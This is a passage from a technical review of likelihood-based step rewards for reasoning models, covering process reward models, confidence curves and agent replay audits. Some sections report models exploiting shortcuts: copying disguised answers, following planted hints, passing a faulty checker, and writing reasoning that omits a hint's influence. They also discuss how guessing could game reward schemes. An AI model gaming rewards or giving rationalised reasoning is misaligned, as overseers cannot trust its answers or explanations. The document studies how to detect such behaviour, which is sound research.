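On the seven benchmarks, net gains beat outcome labels by only 0.2 points, and plain gains fell 1.8 points short of them. The evidence for step labels is stronger on the physics problems. The ProcessBench scores are the best evidence that changes in likelihood carry information about individual steps, because people marked the mistakes in that test. But the scores come from a PRM trained on more than a million labelled chains, and such a model can average out errors in its labels. A trainer that uses step gains directly as rewards also uses their errors.

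Royer and colleagues found that plain gains are least reliable when the correct answer is long, as in programming. One misplaced token can make a program fail while leaving its text almost the same as the reference, so the reference's likelihood can rise steadily as the chain heads towards a program that doesn't work. However, more than half of the net gain's lead over the plain gain comes from the medical benchmark, where the net gain scored 57.7% and the plain gain 49.0%. In *RAWR*, a revised version of the paper, Royer, Hedström and colleagues (2026) add that the net gain correlates with human judgments of step quality. The original paper doesn't use these PRMs in reinforcement learning.

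Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, subtract the average rise of four wrong answers from the correct answer's rise, instead of using only the strongest wrong answer. Labelling took 84% less time than with eight completions per step. On PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgment, their process reward model scored 58.8, compared with 38.8 for one trained on completions. They found the gains noisy in the earliest steps, when the model is far from any answer. Using completions for the first step and gains for the rest raised the score to 60.7 and still reduced labelling time by 70%.

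### The model's own answer

Most studies of how a model's confidence develops during reasoning track its confidence in the answer it eventually gives. This matches the reference answer only when the chain ends correctly. In a chain that ends wrongly, the model's answer becomes more probable while the reference answer usually becomes less probable.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) give an example from a model that answers questions about images. The correct answer is 2 inches, but the model's confidence in 3 inches rises as its reasoning converges on that number. They conclude that after a chain of reasoning, the likelihood of the model's answer increasingly reflects agreement with the chain rather than the chance of being right. A reward based on the reference answer would penalise this chain, but not one that reached 2 inches through a mistaken step. *When Does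 a Language Model Commit?* (2026) likewise treats when a model's preference settles and whether the model will be right as separate questions.

Sometimes the model's answer is fixed before the reasoning begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls such an answer "pre-committed" and the reasoning that follows "post-hoc". If the model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, all the steps together can raise it by at most 0.05, however sound they are. If the fixed answer is wrong, the probability of the correct one may stay low throughout. In both cases the gains are close to zero, and rescaling them in training will mostly magnify noise.

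Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, measured how often reasoning changes a model's first answer to multiple-choice questions covering common sense, law-school entrance problems and graduate-level science. Models trained to imitate the chains of DeepSeek-R1 changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-following models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. For the instruction-following models, confidence in the final answer was usually flat from start to finish, except on hard questions. For the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains, it often jumped at the last step.

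A flat curve doesn't prove that the reasoning is a rationalisation. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added misleading hints to the questions and examined cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. In some cases, the model left the hint's influence out of its reasoning, yet its confidence in the suggested answer rose as it reasoned. In others, it openly credited the hint, and its confidence stayed flat because it was high from the start.

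How often models settle early depends on the task. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two Qwen2.5 models after the first step of their solutions to grade-school problems. Fewer than 5% of the attempts that ended correctly already produced the right answer at that point. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined only errors on multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8% of these errors, the model had settled on its wrong answer by the midpoint of the chain.

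A model that settles on its answer later isn't necessarily reasoning better either. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited a medical model before and after training on another model's reasoning chains. After training, the model gave its eventual answer a probability of 0.64 before any reasoning, down from 0.75, but the audit found that its reasoning had become worse.

### One sentence that settles the answer

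Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced three recent open models to answer after each sentence of their reasoning. On competition mathematics, the largest single rise in gpt-oss-20b's confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Confidence was usually close to its starting or final level. Gemma-4-26B tended to settle after 13% to 23% of its tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

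These figures cover only chains in which reasoning mattered, because the researchers dropped questions that the model could answer correctly straight away and chains in which confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5. This selection makes large jumps more common. The researchers also measured confidence in whichever answer the model favoured at each point, but in a correct chain the decisive jump should appear in the step gains too.

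To test whether the sentences before the jump matter, the researchers altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers up to and including the decisive sentence, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. The comparison makes changes to the later text look somewhat less harmful, because in those runs the model could still read the intact earlier part. Even so, it suggests that the answer depends on the earlier sentences, though most of them barely raise confidence.

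### Early confidence as a sign of a shortcut

A model can also be confident early because it has found a way to avoid solving the problem. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on mathematics problems whose answers were disguised as problem numbers. The models learned to copy the number and write plausible reasoning around it. The researchers cut each chain at several points, forced an answer and measured how often that answer received the reward. Models using the shortcut could get the reward after a small part of the chain. For one 3-billion-parameter model, this test identified shortcut responses with an F1 score near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a larger model that read the reasoning. The test measures expected reward, which also counts wrong answers that a faulty checker accepts.

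In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) include a test of the reference answer's likelihood. They created three kinds of shortcut for mathematics problems. In the first, the prompt gave the correct answer as a Stanford professor's opinion. In the second, the question's number was the answer. In the third, the checker used in training also accepted any multiple of 5. A response counted as a shortcut if it passed only because of the hint or the faulty checker.

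Each chain's score is its average confidence over the course of the reasoning, so an early rise gives a high score. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Shortcut | Likelihood of the reference answer | Agreement among eight sampled answers | Concentration of the next-token probabilities |
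|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint | 0.748 | 0.702 | 0.784 |
| Answer as question number | 0.947 | 0.923 | 0.874 |
| Checker accepts multiples of 5 | 0.100 | 0.941 | 0.904 |

Reference-answer likelihood works well when the shortcut leads to the correct answer. With the faulty checker, the ranking reverses because the model settles early on some multiple of 5 and the true answer stays improbable. The other two measures track whichever answer is most probable under the model, so they still detect the shortcut. The pattern was the same but weaker on programming problems, with values of 0.630, 0.749 and 0.307.

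The likelihood has different strengths as a reward. In the faulty-checker example, it would rightly withhold credit from the multiple of 5. If the question contains a hint, the correct answer may already be probable before the first step, leaving little room for any step to raise its probability. The risk is greatest when the policy picks up the hint in its opening sentence, because that sentence then gets nearly all the gain. A discount like PACR's, which favours early rises, would increase such a chain's advantage.

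### Replaying an agent's decisions

Human labels say whether a step is correct, not whether it changed the outcome. To measure that, a researcher can return to a decision, have the agent take a different action and see how often it still succeeds. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, did this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the agent. The importance of a decision is

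replay contrast = success rate after the original action − average success rate after four alternatives

The audit covered 172 decisions from 43 attempts. It ran 16 continuations for each of the five actions at every decision, then repeated the whole procedure with a different random seed, for a total of 172 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520 continuations.

Before using the contrasts to judge anything else, Zhang checked whether the two runs agreed. Their values had a correlation of 0.736, but their rankings had one of only 0.330. One run was enough to rule out a contrast of zero for only 3 of the 172 decisions. This is partly because 16 continuations per action, with a success rate near 0.5, leave a standard error of about 0.14 in each contrast, and most single decisions probably have a smaller effect than that. Agreement was better within attempts, with a median rank correlation of 0.60, but 14 of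 the 43 attempts had too many ties to compute one.

The audit did not test answer likelihood, and household tasks have no written answer to score. It compared the contrasts with a 72-billion-parameter judge's ratings of each action as −1, 0 or 1, and with hindsight likelihood, the probability that a model gives to an action when shown how the attempt ended. In an earlier set of replays with three continuations per action, the median rank correlation with the contrasts was 0.114 for the judge's ratings and 0.019, indistinguishable from zero, for hindsight likelihood.

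Hindsight likelihood is the closest of these to the step gain. PACR derives a step's gain as the log of a ratio, the step's probability given the answer divided by its ordinary probability. The audited hindsight score isn't divided by the ordinary probability, so it can be high for an action that the agent would have taken anyway. A weak result for either measure therefore doesn't imply a weak result for the other.

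Zhang also used the signals to choose where to intervene in 30 failed attempts. Changing the action at the decision with the lowest hindsight likelihood raised success by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the original action there, and by 3.3 points over changing the action at a random decision, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3 for the second comparison. Choosing the decision where the agent had been least confident gave the same figures, largely because the two methods picked the same decision in 23 of the 30 attempts. Most of the benefit may therefore come from finding a better action, wherever the change is made. The same comparison with random steps would be a useful test of answer likelihood on questions with a reference answer.

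### A guess stated early

Suppose the policy opens its solution to the counting problem with "The answer is probably 47" and then works the problem out correctly. The guess raises the answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.90, a log-probability gain of 3.81. The working that follows adds almost nothing, so if each step receives only its own gain, the guess gets nearly all the credit.

The average reward for guessing is lower than this suggests, because most guesses are wrong. Suppose the policy guesses 47 only 2% of the time, and any other guess lowers the probability of 47 to 0.002, a gain of −2.30. The average gain from guessing is then 0.02 × 3.81 − 0.98 × 2.30 = −2.18. If a trainer rewards only new highs, as SWAP does, wrong guesses are no longer penalized. The average becomes +0.08, and the policy can guess again. SWAP limits this by giving step rewards only to chains with correct final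 answers, but a lucky guess in such a chain can still be credited.

For search agents, IG-Search reduces the problem by comparing with random documents, and CIGPO does so by using a separate scorer that isn't given the policy's reasoning. Neither remedy works for mathematics, where the reasoning is what needs scoring. Another option is to use a written reference solution as the target, as P2S does. A bare number in the prefix does little to predict this longer text, unless the solution keeps repeating the answer. A trainer could also delete any statement of the answer from the prefix before scoring it, though the remaining text may still give the answer away.

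### A correction that looks like no progress

Suppose the policy gives the wrong answer, 53, a probability of 0.80 and the correct answer, 47, a probability of 0.02. It then writes that some numbers may have been counted twice. The probability of 53 drops to 0.30, and the difference spreads over other answers. The probability of 47 stays at 0.02 because the policy hasn't yet worked out how many numbers to subtract. The step gain is therefore zero, even though the step identifies the mistake.

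The step makes progress when measured against the correct answer's strongest rival, as the gap between their log-probabilities shrinks from 3.69 to 2.71. Net information gain as Royer and colleagues define it would still give this step a poor label, because it compares the prefix with the question alone, where the gap was 1.61. Correcting steps would therefore get poor labels until the gap is back down to 1.61. Measuring the change since the previous step would fix this.

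SWAP's running maximum has a similar drawback, because it gives no reward for a repair that only restores an earlier likelihood. Ordinary gains handle this case better because they penalize the mistake as much as they reward the repair, so the policy can't increase its total reward by making mistakes on purpose.

No likelihood measure gives much credit to a check that finds nothing wrong. In the chains that Scalena and colleagues studied, models often kept questioning and rechecking an answer they had settled on, and its probability hardly changed. Much of that text may be useless, but a habit of checking is valuable because it finds errors in a few chains. When the reward is computed separately for each chain, checking raises it only in those few.

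### A necessary step that earns nothing

A step that sets up the solution may not raise the answer's probability, as with the equation in the earlier fraction problem. The jumps that Scalena and colleagues observed suggest that this is common, because most of the rise comes at one sentence and little comes during the text that makes the rise possible.

IGPO can pass some credit back to the set-up by adding up all later gains, and SWAP can do so by using long steps. P2S and progressive point matching can credit the equation itself, but only if they have a good solution to compare with.

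Another option is to use a trained reader's probabilities instead of the policy's. In the arithmetic test by Ton and colleagues, the two products received nearly all the information gain and the final sum almost none, perhaps because the supervisor had learned to do the addition. The policy might have shown the opposite pattern if it had been forced to answer before adding. The better the reader is at finishing the work, the more credit moves from the last calculation to the steps that made it possible. But if the reader can solve the whole problem from the question alone, no step would receive any credit.

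Completions measure the value of a set-up most directly, because the policy continues from it and uses it. The mixed labels of Lee and colleagues use completions only for the first step, where gains are noisiest, and likelihoods for the rest. But a decisive equation can come later, and a trainer would have to know where to look for it before sampling extra completions there.
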